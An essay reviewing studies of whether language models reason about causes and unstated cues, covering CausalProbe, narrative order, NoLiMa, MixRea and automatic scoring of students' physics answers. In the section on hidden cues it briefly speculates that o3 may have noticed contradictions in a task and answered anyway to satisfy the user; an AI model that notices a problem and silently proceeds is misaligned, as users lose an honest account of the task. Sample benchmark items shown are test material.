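If a model finds a causal relation because it has read about it many times, it may do worse when the events are new. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed that models have only level-1 causal reasoning, retrieving causal knowledge from their parameters or from the text in front of them. Level-2 reasoning would derive causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model. For example, a model can recall that smoking causes lung cancer, but it would have to work out what might follow from turning railway stations into social hubs, because few people have written about that. The distinction borrows from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, though Chi and colleagues don't regard the slower, level-2 reasoning as always better.

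To test their hypothesis, Chi and colleagues built a benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data of all four models they tested ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, each of which asks for a cause or an effect and comes with a short background passage. The benchmark has an easier and a harder version with 3,461 questions each, and the wrong options in the harder version include made-up causal claims. They compared the results with three earlier benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they asked the questions directly.

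| Benchmark | Source of the material | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75 | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68 | 78 | 81 | 86 |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| CausalProbe, easier | News from 2024 | 62 | 72 | 73 | 76 |
| CausalProbe, harder | News from 2024 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 69 |

Every model did worst on the new material. Chi and colleagues conclude that the main reason was the freshness of the text, but their own table gives reason to doubt this, because the difficulty of the questions clearly matters a lot too. The two versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles, yet models scored five to seven points lower on the harder one. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer. The benchmarks also differ in who wrote them, how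 long they are and how tempting the wrong options are. COPA offers two options and CausalProbe appears to offer four, so guessing gets more questions right on COPA. A fairer test would turn old and new articles into questions in exactly the same way.

Chi and colleagues also tested statistically whether the CausalProbe questions were new to the models. The test assumes that unfamiliar text contains more words to which a model assigns very low probability. On one version of this measure, where a higher score indicates less familiar text, Llama 3 scored 12.2 on COPA and only 7.3 on the easier CausalProbe questions. Contrary to expectation, this seems to suggest that the CausalProbe questions were more familiar. The publication dates are better evidence that the models hadn't been trained on these articles, although they may have been trained on text about similar events.

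The comparison with people is more convincing. Seventeen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, each answered 20 of the harder questions and averaged 87%. Claude 3 Opus scored 69% on the full set, and 73% on 232 questions that at least two out of three volunteers answered correctly. Bad questions can explain only part of this gap, so the models of early 2024 did have a weakness.

This may not be the weakness Chi and colleagues had in mind, because their definition of level-1 reasoning includes retrieving a causal relation from the context. If the background passage contains the answer, a model that misses it has failed at level 1, and the question can't show whether the model can reason at level 2. The benchmark also leaves out intermediate events, so it can't measure how well a model supplies the steps in a chain.

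### The argument from next-word prediction

Chi and colleagues also argue that the way language models work keeps them at level 1. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model produces each word on the basis of the words before it.
2. The order of words in a text is often not the order of causes and effects.
3. Learning to predict the next word therefore teaches a model common ways of expressing causal knowledge, and not the causal relations themselves.
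4. So a model will tend to go wrong when an unfamiliar text doesn't present events in causal order, or when a common phrase would be causally false in the context.
5. Its causal reasoning therefore depends mainly on recalling what its training text got right.

Knowing what makes streets flood helps a model predict what follows "The streets flooded because". Models produce one word at a time, but this describes only their output, so it doesn't show that the computation behind it can't involve reasoning about causes. People also speak one word at a time, and they can reason about causes.

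Writers often mention effects before causes, but they mark the direction with words like "because" and "due to", and a model has access to all of the preceding text.

Chi and colleagues' argument is weak where they claim that prediction teaches a model only common expressions. This would follow if a model could predict text well without representing which event causes which, but they don't show that it can. They even concede that a model may have seen the same causal relation worded in so many ways that it can still infer the right one in a complex text. They head this part of the paper with the claim that such models are "not necessarily causal", which is about as much as their argument supports. That is much weaker than their claim that models *cannot* perform genuine causal reasoning.

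Balesni and colleagues' experiment with favourite programming languages also counts against the conclusion, because their model sometimes gave answers it could not have copied from any text. The facts it combined weren't causal, but the argument from next-word prediction isn't specific to causes, so if it worked, it should have ruled out this result too.

### Causal parrots

In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they mimic language by probability without understanding it. Zečević and colleagues applied the idea to causation in their 2023 paper *Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal*. On this view, a model that outputs "smoking causes cancer" is repeating a sentence pattern.

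*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. Supplying a missing cause in a text is often an inference of this kind. Floridi and colleagues accept that models produce plausible explanations and come close to human level at choosing the better of two, but they attribute this to patterns of explanation in the training text. They argue that a model proposes explanations without testing them against reality, and that one trained only on astrology would give astrological answers.

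A person who had read nothing but astrology would give astrological explanations too, so the example shows that a model depends on its sources, but not whether it draws inferences from them. The fact that the process is statistical doesn't settle this either. Floridi and colleagues themselves mention that Bayesian networks, which are statistical models, can find the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. The objection about testing is stronger, because a model with no outside tools can't check its explanation by looking at the lawn, although a person interpreting a text usually can't either.

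Statistical knowledge is often enough to infer implicit steps, because readers already know most of them. Someone who reads "there is more CO2, so plants grow more" and thinks of photosynthesis is recalling a school lesson they have probably never tested. If a model retrieves the same step and checks that it fits, it has done what the text requires, whether or not this counts as "genuine" causal reasoning.

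Recall is less reliable when a text describes something unusual. If a writer claims that lack of sleep made someone happier, a model that relies on its training data may replace this with the more common claim that lack of sleep makes people unhappy. Researchers can test this prediction, along with the prediction that models will struggle when a text mentions effects before causes.

### Stories told backwards

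Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested both predictions. They had language models invent causal chains and turn them into about 2,500 short stories, some told from first cause to last effect and others in reverse. One reversed story begins with a charity fundraiser, traces it back to a wine tasting that attracted generous guests, and then traces the wine tasting back to an art exhibition. The stories state every link outright. Team members who hadn't seen the original chains read 100 of the stories and recovered the right order 98% of the time.

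The researchers then asked whether one event in a story caused another. They report most fully on GPT-4o, which did very well when the story followed the causal order. It did worse on the reversed stories, and worse still as the chains got longer. Telling it to think step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference.

However, GPT-4o could usually recover the whole chain. The researchers had it list the events in causal order, then read the answers off the list themselves. The results were as good for reversed stories as for the others. The improvement disappeared when they gave the list back to the model together with the story. Yamin and colleagues suspect that seeing the story again made the model return to the shortcut of treating the first event mentioned as the cause.

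This result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. GPT-4o relied on the order of mention, as Chi and colleagues would predict, and Yamin and colleagues' evidence for this is more direct than anything in the reversal test. But the same model could put the events in the right order when the task required it. Training on next-word prediction evidently didn't prevent it from working out the causal order, though it didn't always do so before answering a question about two events.

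For the other prediction, Yamin and colleagues took causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. They looked for pairs of events whose connection was unusual according to the model, such as streambank erosion leading to higher prices. The stories presented events in causal order, so the order couldn't explain wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

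| Story | Does the link conflict with what the model expects? | Asked directly | Step by step | Read off the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Assembled from real sentences | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Some of the model's "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, so the drop from over 99% to 67% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model relied on prior knowledge instead of the story. One story assembled from real sentences says that fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and that "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. That age range includes young children, who don't work in mines or factories, so the second sentence must originally have been about other accidents. A careful reader could accept both sentences and still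 doubt that the story shows fatigue causing those injuries. Reading the answer off a list avoids this problem by counting every earlier event in the chain as a cause of every later one.

This objection is weaker for the stories that a language model wrote, which were meant to be coherent. The result for those stories probably does show GPT-4o falling back on what usually happens. Anyone using a similar model to analyse an unusual argument would do well to have it write out the argument's causal chain first. Newer reasoning models may do this unprompted, but these experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024.

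### Filling in missing sentences

Yamin and colleagues' stories state every link, so they test whether a model can follow a chain but not whether it can supply a missing link. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three consecutive sentences from a text and had models write replacements. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, has 9,142 such gaps in five-sentence everyday stories, short stories based on pictures, news articles and Wikipedia articles.

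They tested 20 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, all from early 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 mini graded each replacement from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the context, coherence with the surrounding text, consistency with the story, and informativeness. With moderately detailed instructions, the average grade was 3.80. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, had the highest average, 4.02. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two largest, never averaged more than 3.71.

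Hossain and colleagues conclude that a bigger model isn't reliably better at this, but that depends on the measure. They also calculated how closely each replacement matched the missing original, and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Gemma 2 2B at the same level of instruction (0.375 against 0.337). The larger model may therefore have been better at working out what the writer actually said. Matching is a crude measure, since a good replacement can use quite different words, but grades are imperfect too, since a smooth replacement can get a high grade while describing the wrong event.

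The grades are only moderately reliable. On a sample of 300 replacements, two human raters agreed with an average kappa of 0.65. Their agreement was lowest, at 0.49, on consistency with the story, the criterion that covers cause and effect. GPT-4.1 mini's grades correlated with the two raters' grades at 0.60 and 0.56. When the researchers used a second model as the grader, one comparison between two models stayed almost the same and another reversed.

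Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the average grade for the ten largest models by only 0.02. The models may have had too little room to reason for this to show that reasoning doesn't help. The researchers limited each output to twice the length of the missing text. If that limit also applied to the step-by-step prompts, a model filling a one-sentence gap had about two sentences for both its reasoning and its answer.

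The effect also varied with the type of text. For gaps in the middle of the everyday stories, prompts that asked for some kind of reasoning raised the share of replacements with an average grade above 4 from 67% to 73%. For news articles, the share fell from 65% to 61%. This may be because readers can often infer the missing part of an everyday story, while reasoning can't recover news details such as the name of a witness or the size of a fine.

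The models did worst on very short texts. When three sentences were missing near the beginning of a five-sentence story, 16% of the replacements got an average grade below 2. For texts of 20 sentences or more, the figure was under 2%. With only two sentences left, many stories would fit, and a model has to invent most of the plot while avoiding claims the context doesn't support.

A removed sentence is a poor stand-in for an implicit step because the writer chose to state it, as with the deleted premises in Gemechu and colleagues' test. Hossain and colleagues didn't sort the removed sentences by the role they played, so their scores combine recoverable causal steps with details that nobody could guess. Their models also saw a placeholder wherever sentences had been removed, whereas writers don't mark where they leave out a step.

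## Noticing an unstated cue when the task does not point to it

Some tasks show a model where something is missing, either with a placeholder or by asking for the events between a cause and an effect. To test whether a model notices a problem without such help, researchers can set the same problem with and without a hint. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) did this with images. One item tells the model to find out from an image of a page whether a container is free of BPA, a chemical in some plastics, but the page contains conflicting information. The hinted version asks whether the page contains a contradiction. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 83% with hints and 31% without them.

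The hinted questions are easier to guess because the answer is yes or no. But if o3 had recognised only 31% of the problems and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored only about 66% with hints, so it could evidently recognise some problems that it didn't mention. It may have missed them when nobody asked, or it may have noticed them and answered anyway, since training rewards models for doing what users request.

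### A second cue hidden in a story

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MixRea*, looked for the same weakness in text. They compare it to inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris in 1999, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

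MixRea's stories come from an older dataset, *Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022). Each short story has four plausible endings, along with questions that each make one ending the best. In one story, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence because hungry groundhogs are nearby. One question is what will probably happen if there are other hungry animals too. The right ending is that the fence keeps out the ground animals but something still eats the vegetables.

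Cai and colleagues took two questions about the same story that had different answers. They kept one as the question (the explicit information) and had GPT-4o write the other's condition into the story (the implicit information). Each answer option combines two events, and the correct option has the right event for both the explicit and the implicit information.

The invented item below follows this recipe. The story now mentions that Cindy has a box of metal spikes, and the question is still what will happen if there are other hungry animals. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 21 models tested, chose each kind of option in the real benchmark.

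| Option | Event that answers the question | Event that depends on the spikes | Chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | Something else eats the vegetables | Cindy puts the spikes on the fence, and they keep the groundhogs out | 67.9% |
| B | Something else eats the vegetables | Cindy leaves the fence as it is | 14.1% |
| C | Nothing eats the vegetables | Cindy puts the spikes on the fence, and they keep the groundhogs out | 8.6% |
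| D | Something else eats the vegetables | Cindy paints her kitchen | 9.4% |

The study doesn't include this breakdown, but it follows from the published figures. Gemini got the explicit part right 91.4% of the time and the implicit part 76.5%, and it picked the unrelated event in 9.4% of items.

Cai and colleagues call that 9.4% the rate at which the model ignored the implicit information, but it could be an underestimate. A model that overlooked the spikes would have no reason to prefer A to B or D, so it might pick D only a third of the time. In that case, Gemini overlooked the cue in up to 28% of items and got a third of those right by luck. It could also have noticed the cue more often than that and drawn the wrong conclusion, which would explain why it chose B more often than D.

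### What the 42.8% counts

*MixRea* has 2,246 questions on 673 stories, an average of 3.3 per story, with different combinations of question and hidden cue. Its headline result is for "consistency", the share of stories for which a model gets every question right. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.8% (288 stories), though it got 67.9% of the individual questions right.

Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. For a story with three questions, the chance of guessing all three correctly is 1 in 64.

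Every model's consistency was below 43%, typically more than 25 points below its accuracy, and Cai and colleagues take this gap as a sign of unstable reasoning. But randomly scattered errors would produce a gap of this kind. With such errors, a model that gets each question right 67.9% of the time will get all three right in 31% of three-question stories. Gemini's 42.8% is higher, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain stories.

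The study has no human score to compare with these. On the original *Possible Stories* questions, people got 92.5% right, and their answers were fully correct for 76.5% of the stories. Those figures come from the majority vote of three people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answers. The original questions also ask for only one event. If people got 92.5% right on each half of a MixRea item, and their errors on the two halves were unrelated, they would get both halves right about 86% of the time. This is a rough guess that assumes GPT-4o's rewriting left the cues clear enough for people to find.

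### Is it blindness?

Cai and colleagues ran three variations to find the source of the errors. The models did well when a question involved only the explicit information or only the implicit information. Accuracy fell considerably when both mattered, even when the story stated both outright, and it fell further when one of them was implicit. So implicitness causes some of the errors, but part of the difficulty lies in combining two pieces of information.

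The comparison with the gorilla is also loose because the gorilla had nothing to do with counting passes, and nobody mentioned it until afterwards. In MixRea, the options refer to events that depend on the cue, and the model is instructed to consider "the logical flow of the story". A reader who sees spikes in two of the four options has good reason to go back and check the story for them. MixRea therefore tests whether a model uses a cue that the options suggest, which ought to be easier than noticing one unaided.

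Cai and colleagues had ten models write questions about each sentence of the story, select the useful ones and then answer. This raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points, while ordinary step-by-step prompting changed it by −1.8 to +2.6 points. Writing questions about every sentence should help a lot if the models' main problem is overlooking relevant sentences, so the small gains suggest that it is not. However, a model may also write poor questions about the sentences it would have overlooked.

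The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so MixRea gives no information about the best models of late 2026.

### When the question and the answer share no words

A cue is also easy to miss if it is buried in a long text and doesn't resemble the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", examines this by adapting the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text. In the usual version, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching those words.

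NoLiMa removes nearly all of this overlap. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Another needle is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Answering it requires two unstated facts, that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat it.

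The instructions allow "strong, logical inferences", which signals that the model may have to infer something, but they don't specify which inference to make or where in the text to look. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by text length, as listed in Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* code repository. A text of 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 words.

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
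|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 88 | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 89 | 70 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 72 | 43 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 30 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74 | 8 | 1 | – |

The first column shows that most of these models had the necessary knowledge and could apply it to a short text. The questions stayed the same as the texts got longer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

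### Why repeated words are easier to find

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers (a "query") that represents what information would be useful there, and compares it with another list (a "key") for every earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token contributes.

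If the question and the needle both contain "Dresden", the two tokens start out with identical representations and are easy to match. If the needle contains "Semper Opera House" instead, the match depends on the model having added something about Dresden to the key before it reaches the question, which comes after the text. At that point the opera house could matter for many other reasons, such as its architect, its orchestra or its place in the story, so the match will usually be weaker.

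Length makes a weak match worse because all the tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. Suppose the needle's match has a score of *s* and each of *N* other tokens has a score of 0. The needle's share of attention is then:

share = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

The scores below are invented, and a real model has many attention calculations running in parallel, but they show the effect:

| | 1,000 other tokens | 32,000 other tokens |
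|---|---|---|
| Repeated word (*s* = 10) | 96% | 41% |
| Association (*s* = 6) | 29% | 1% |

The repeated word still gets much of the attention in the longer text, while the association almost disappears. Modarressi and colleagues also found that models did better when the question shared words with the needle, and worse when an irrelevant sentence contained the question's key word. Both results fit this explanation. Relying on a word match that leads to the wrong sentence is a shortcut much like relying on "not" in the ARCT warrants, and a grader that looks for the rubric's keywords may make a similar mistake.

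Small models still have this problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. Its accuracy fell less, from 86.4% to 77.0%, on a more ordinary question-answering task at the same lengths. Adjusting how the model represents the positions of words raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, so the model had learned some associations that it originally failed to use.

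### Reasoning models and newer results

Writing out a chain of thought could help with this kind of search. A model that writes "Dresden's landmarks include the Semper Opera House" has added words from the needle to its input, and can then look for a literal match. On the ten hardest question-needle pairs, a chain of thought raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 56% to 73% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 9% to 10% at 32,000.

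Reasoning models did better on the same ten pairs, but their scores also fell on longer texts. According to Adobe Research, o3 fell from 100% on short texts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.1% to 58.6%. These pairs were the hardest for earlier models, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the full test.

A model may answer correctly by guessing rather than by finding the needle. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, therefore used part of NoLiMa but required models to cite the lines that supported their answers. They built texts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens, and their tests included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

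Banerjee and colleagues found that having to cite evidence can help a model reason. But when the evidence was in two places, models sometimes gave the right answer while citing only part of the evidence. And when a planted sentence contradicted common knowledge, correct answers came with correct citations much less often. GPT-4o had similar trouble with stories whose causal links were unusual, where its prior knowledge could override the text.

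The NoLiMa scores above are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much the lack of shared words still hinders the best models of late 2026.

### Simple entailments in 2023

Earlier models missed much simpler inferences than these. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave models two sentences and asked whether the second was true, false or undetermined given the first. For example, if Crown Princess Mary has given birth, then someone has given birth. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 got at most 53% of items of this type right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 84% and 100%. The majority vote of three people was right on 97.55% of items across all types.

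Some items depended on presupposition, meaning what a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. "We are happy that Mary has given birth" presupposes that she has, but "I hope Mary has given birth" does not. Basmov and colleagues found that phrases like "we are happy that" or "she realised that" made OpenAI's models more likely to say that the second sentence followed, whether or not it did. For example, "the owner was aware that these people were allegedly living in the home" doesn't establish that they were living there.

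Even without such phrases, no model did well with "allegedly" and similar adverbs. The older version of GPT-4 scored highest, at 70%, and every other model scored 38% or less. The newer version had been perfect on the "someone" items but did badly here, so part of its success on those items probably came from a tendency to answer that one statement follows from another.

These results are for models that are now three years old, so they shouldn't be used to describe current ones. If a model can work out that a vegan can't eat brandade, at least in a short text, it can very probably work out that a princess is someone. But scores for recent models on Basmov and colleagues' items are hard to find, and "allegedly" is a different kind of problem because the model has to avoid making an inference.

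### Guessing what the examiner had in mind

One could object that all such tests reward guessing the examiner's intention. Someone who passes an exam on the second attempt may feel relieved or proud, and a question that accepts only one of these answers measures something other than understanding. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues collected 5,000 plausibility ratings for the answers to 250 questions from two benchmarks. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the official one.

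This objection is weak against NoLiMa. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly when the text was short, so the intended answers can't be very obscure. Each model's score on short texts can serve as the baseline instead of a human score, and is probably a better one, since a person reading 24,000 words might well forget the relevant detail.

MixRea is more vulnerable because its cue may leave more than one ending plausible. Ashida and Sugawara deliberately chose endings that were all plausible and relied on a clearly worded question to make one of them best. In MixRea, Cai and colleagues moved one of the two conditions into the story and made it subtle, and a subtler condition does less to rule out the other endings. For example, Cindy might own spikes but never think of putting them on the fence. Several language models voted on the answers, and people reviewed 958 of the 2,246 items,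 but agreement among the models may only show that they make the same guess.

A human baseline would help, because people who didn't know how the items were made could agree on the official answers only if the stories supported them. But a low human score could mean either that the items were bad or that people had overlooked the cues, as they overlook the gorilla. To find out which, researchers would have to test a second group after pointing out the cues. If this group agreed on the official answers and the first group didn't, the cues would be fair but easy to miss, and a model that missed them would be making a mistake that people also make.

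## Scoring a physics explanation written in weak language

Anyone who marks an explanation has to infer the student's understanding from the wording, and a clumsy sentence can hide a correct idea. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, tested whether automatic scorers underrate students' understanding of physics when the wording is weak. They used 116 answers by Grade 9 students in Hamburg to a question about two astronauts.

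During a spacewalk, two astronauts' radio link fails. One shouts as loudly as he can, but the other can't hear him. When he presses his helmet against his colleague's, the colleague hears him faintly. The students had to explain both observations. The answer is that sound needs a material to travel through. Space has no air to carry the shout, but once the helmets touch, the sound can pass through them.

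The answers came from an earlier project on how teachers mark, which Feser, Höttecke and Ehmke describe in *Testitems zur qualitativen Untersuchung der Ressourcen von Physiklehrkräften beim Bewerten schriftlicher Schülerleistungen* (2016). They gave the question to 128 students in seven classes, and 116 wrote an answer. The answers averaged only 35 words.

### One score for physics and one for language

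An expert in physics education gave every answer two scores. The score for understanding runs from 0 to 2:

| Score | Explanation is | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inconsistent | "Because these helmets come so close together." |
| 1 | Partly consistent | "The sound is transmitted via the helmets." |
| 2 | Consistent | Space has no air to carry the sound, but touching helmets vibrate and pass it on |

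The example that scores 1 is correct, but it doesn't explain the silence before the helmets touched.

The language score runs from 0 to 4, with up to two points for vocabulary and two for sentence structure. Everyday spoken words and short or incomplete sentences score low, while technical terms and compact, well-connected sentences score high. Spelling and punctuation don't count.

### Nine trained classifiers and two language models

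Feser and Tschisgale compared the expert's scores for understanding with those of eleven automatic scorers. Nine of these were conventional systems that each combined an embedding model with a classifier. The embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier, trained on answers the expert has scored, predicts a score from that list. They used three embedding models (one for German, one for many languages and one for German science education) and three types of classifier. They trained each system on nine tenths of the answers, had it score the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had scored all of them.

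Such a system could easily learn the shortcut of treating weak language as a sign of weak physics. The shortcut would often give the right score, because students who explained the physics well also tended to write well (a correlation of 0.50).

The other two scorers were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025, which the researchers did not train on scored answers. The researchers gave them a prompt with the question, the rubric and seven scored example answers. They instructed the models to allow for what ninth-graders typically know and to judge only the content, stating that language "must play no role".

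The prompt asked for a score followed by a short justification. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it had to choose a score before writing any reasoning, while GPT-5-mini, which is a reasoning model, could work through the answer before scoring it. Each model scored every answer ten times because its output can vary from run to run.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Nine trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
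| Same score as the expert | 72.5% | 74.4% | 67.2–78.4% |
| Under-credited | 23.0% | 15.0% | 6.0–14.7% |
| Over-credited | 4.5% | 10.6% | 12.1–19.0% |

The two language models had almost the same level of agreement, and their quadratic weighted kappas were also close, at 0.67 and 0.68. But GPT-4.1 under-credited answers five times as often as it over-credited them, so it would lower a class's scores overall. When the classifiers erred, they tended to over-credit.

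### Whether weak language made under-crediting more likely

To find out whether the errors depended on language, Feser and Tschisgale sorted each score into under-credited, correct or over-credited, and fitted a regression to the results. For under-crediting, it has this form:

ln(chance of under-crediting / chance of agreement) = *a* + *b* × understanding + *c* × language

The expert gave both scores on the right, and the ratio on the left is the odds of under-crediting. If *c* is negative, weaker language raises those odds.

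The regression has to include the expert's score for understanding, because that score limits which errors are possible. A scorer can't under-credit an answer that deserves 0 or over-credit one that deserves 2. A scorer that gave every answer a 1 without reading it would under-credit all the best explanations and over-credit all the worst. Since the best explanations also tend to be well written, this scorer would seem biased against good writing. This false pattern disappears when you compare only answers with the same score for understanding. Otherwise, it could partly or completely hide a real bias against weak writers.

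For GPT-4.1, *a* is −1.68, *b* is 2.32 and *c* is −0.89. One point less for language therefore multiplies the odds of under-crediting by e^0.89, or about 2.4. The paper doesn't convert this into percentages, but they follow from its figures. For an answer to which the expert gave full marks for understanding, the fitted chance that GPT-4.1 gives less is roughly:

| Language score | Chance of under-crediting |
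|---|---|
| 4 | 35% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 1 | 89% |

These percentages are rough, since the standard error implies that the true multiplier could be from about 1.3 to 4.7. They show that GPT-4.1 graded well-written answers strictly too.

All eleven scorers were more likely to give too little credit to answers written in weaker language. Each one-point drop in the language score multiplied the odds of under-crediting by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the scorer. The effect was statistically significant for five scorers, including GPT-4.1. For GPT-5-mini, the multiplier was 2.3, but the effect was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

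The shortage of significant results isn't surprising, because each trained classifier under-credited only 7 to 17 answers, which is very little data for estimating an effect. But eleven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all rely on the same 116 answers and the same expert's scores. One peculiarity in those scores could affect every result.

Only two scorers clearly over-credited well-written answers, both classifiers that used the embedding model for science education. If the scorers simply rewarded good writing, the others should have done so too. Feser and Tschisgale's explanation is that vague words and loose sentences make evidence of understanding harder to find, but good writing can't supply missing evidence. This fits the results for most of the classifiers, which over-credited at least as many answers as they under-credited, enough for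 a bias toward good writing to show. GPT-4.1 over-credited only about five answers per run, too few to show whether language mattered.

### Did the weaker writers explain as much?

Two answers can contain different amounts of physics and both score 2 for understanding. *Physiklehrkräfte korrigieren Schülertexte* ("Physics teachers mark students' texts"; Feser, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the project, includes eight answers with their scores. Answers A and C both got 2 for this part of the physics, but A got 0 for language and C got 4.

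Answer A says that nothing in space lets sound through, and that sound then comes through the helmets because it can pass through glass. Answer C uses the terms "vacuum" and "sound waves", and adds that the air inside the helmet carries the voice and that vibrations in the glass pass it on. C is better written, but it also explains more. If a model scores A lower than C, the reason could be the missing detail and not the wording.

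Researchers wrote A by rewording a student's answer. The student had written that there is no air in space and that the glass conducts the sound waves. The researchers changed "no air" to "nothing" and the sound waves to a "tone" that goes through glass. It's unclear whether this changed only the language, because knowing that sound is a wave is part of the physics, and a student who never mentions waves may not know it.

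Six more experts, trained to use the same rubric, scored the eight answers. All six gave C a 2 for understanding, but four gave A only a 1. Another weakly worded answer, E, had also received a 2 from the first two raters, but five of the six new raters gave it a 1. Answer E explains that there is no air outside for the scream to come through, and that when the astronauts hold on to each other, they can feel the screams and hear something faintly. It implies, but never says, that the sound travels through the helmets.

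This is a problem for the comparison with the automatic scorers. When a model gives a 1 to an answer like A or E, the analysis counts it as under-crediting, although most of the six experts would have given the same score. Two answers are too few to show how often this happened among the 116, but they raise the possibility that the expert who scored the full set gave weak writers the benefit of the doubt. If so, some of the apparent bias would come from that expert's generous scoring.

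Feser and Tschisgale report strong agreement among the six raters, with a Kendall's W of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But W measures only whether raters put the answers in the same order, so all six could still be stricter than the original expert.

They also report that a second expert, who scored about a third of the answers, agreed closely with the first. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 for understanding and 0.91 for language. According to the thesis, however, the raters reached these figures only after discussing their disagreements and clarifying the rubrics. Before that, alpha was 0.73 for understanding and 0.45 for language, and Feser treats anything below 0.667 as unsatisfactory. Random errors in the language scores would normally make the effect of language look smaller, so they probably didn't create it. Generosity toward weak writers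 is a more serious worry because it isn't random.

### Weak wording and missing steps

An answer can state every step in poor language, as A roughly does, or leave out a step in perfectly good language. These two answers are invented, and we can suppose that their writers understand the physics equally well:

- **Invented answer 1:** Space has no air, so there is nothing to carry the shout. When the helmets touch, the shout makes the first helmet vibrate. The vibration passes into the second helmet and then into the air inside it, and the other astronaut hears it.
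- **Invented answer 2:** Space has no air, so there is nothing to carry the shout. That changes when the helmets touch.

Invented answer 2 implies that something now carries the shout, presumably the helmets. The writer may have thought this too obvious to state, since the question mentions the helmets.

A strict scorer would find no explanation of how the sound gets across and give a 1. That would under-credit this student, who knows that the helmets carry it. A more generous scorer would use its own knowledge that solids carry sound to fill in the missing step and give a 2. That would be right for this student, but it would over-credit one who wrote the same words while believing that touching helmets let air pass between them, or that sound needs a shorter distance. The rubric's example of a 0, about the helmets being so close together, shows that some students do explain the sound by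 closeness alone. The two sentences of invented answer 2 don't show which kind of student wrote them, but a teacher could find out by asking.

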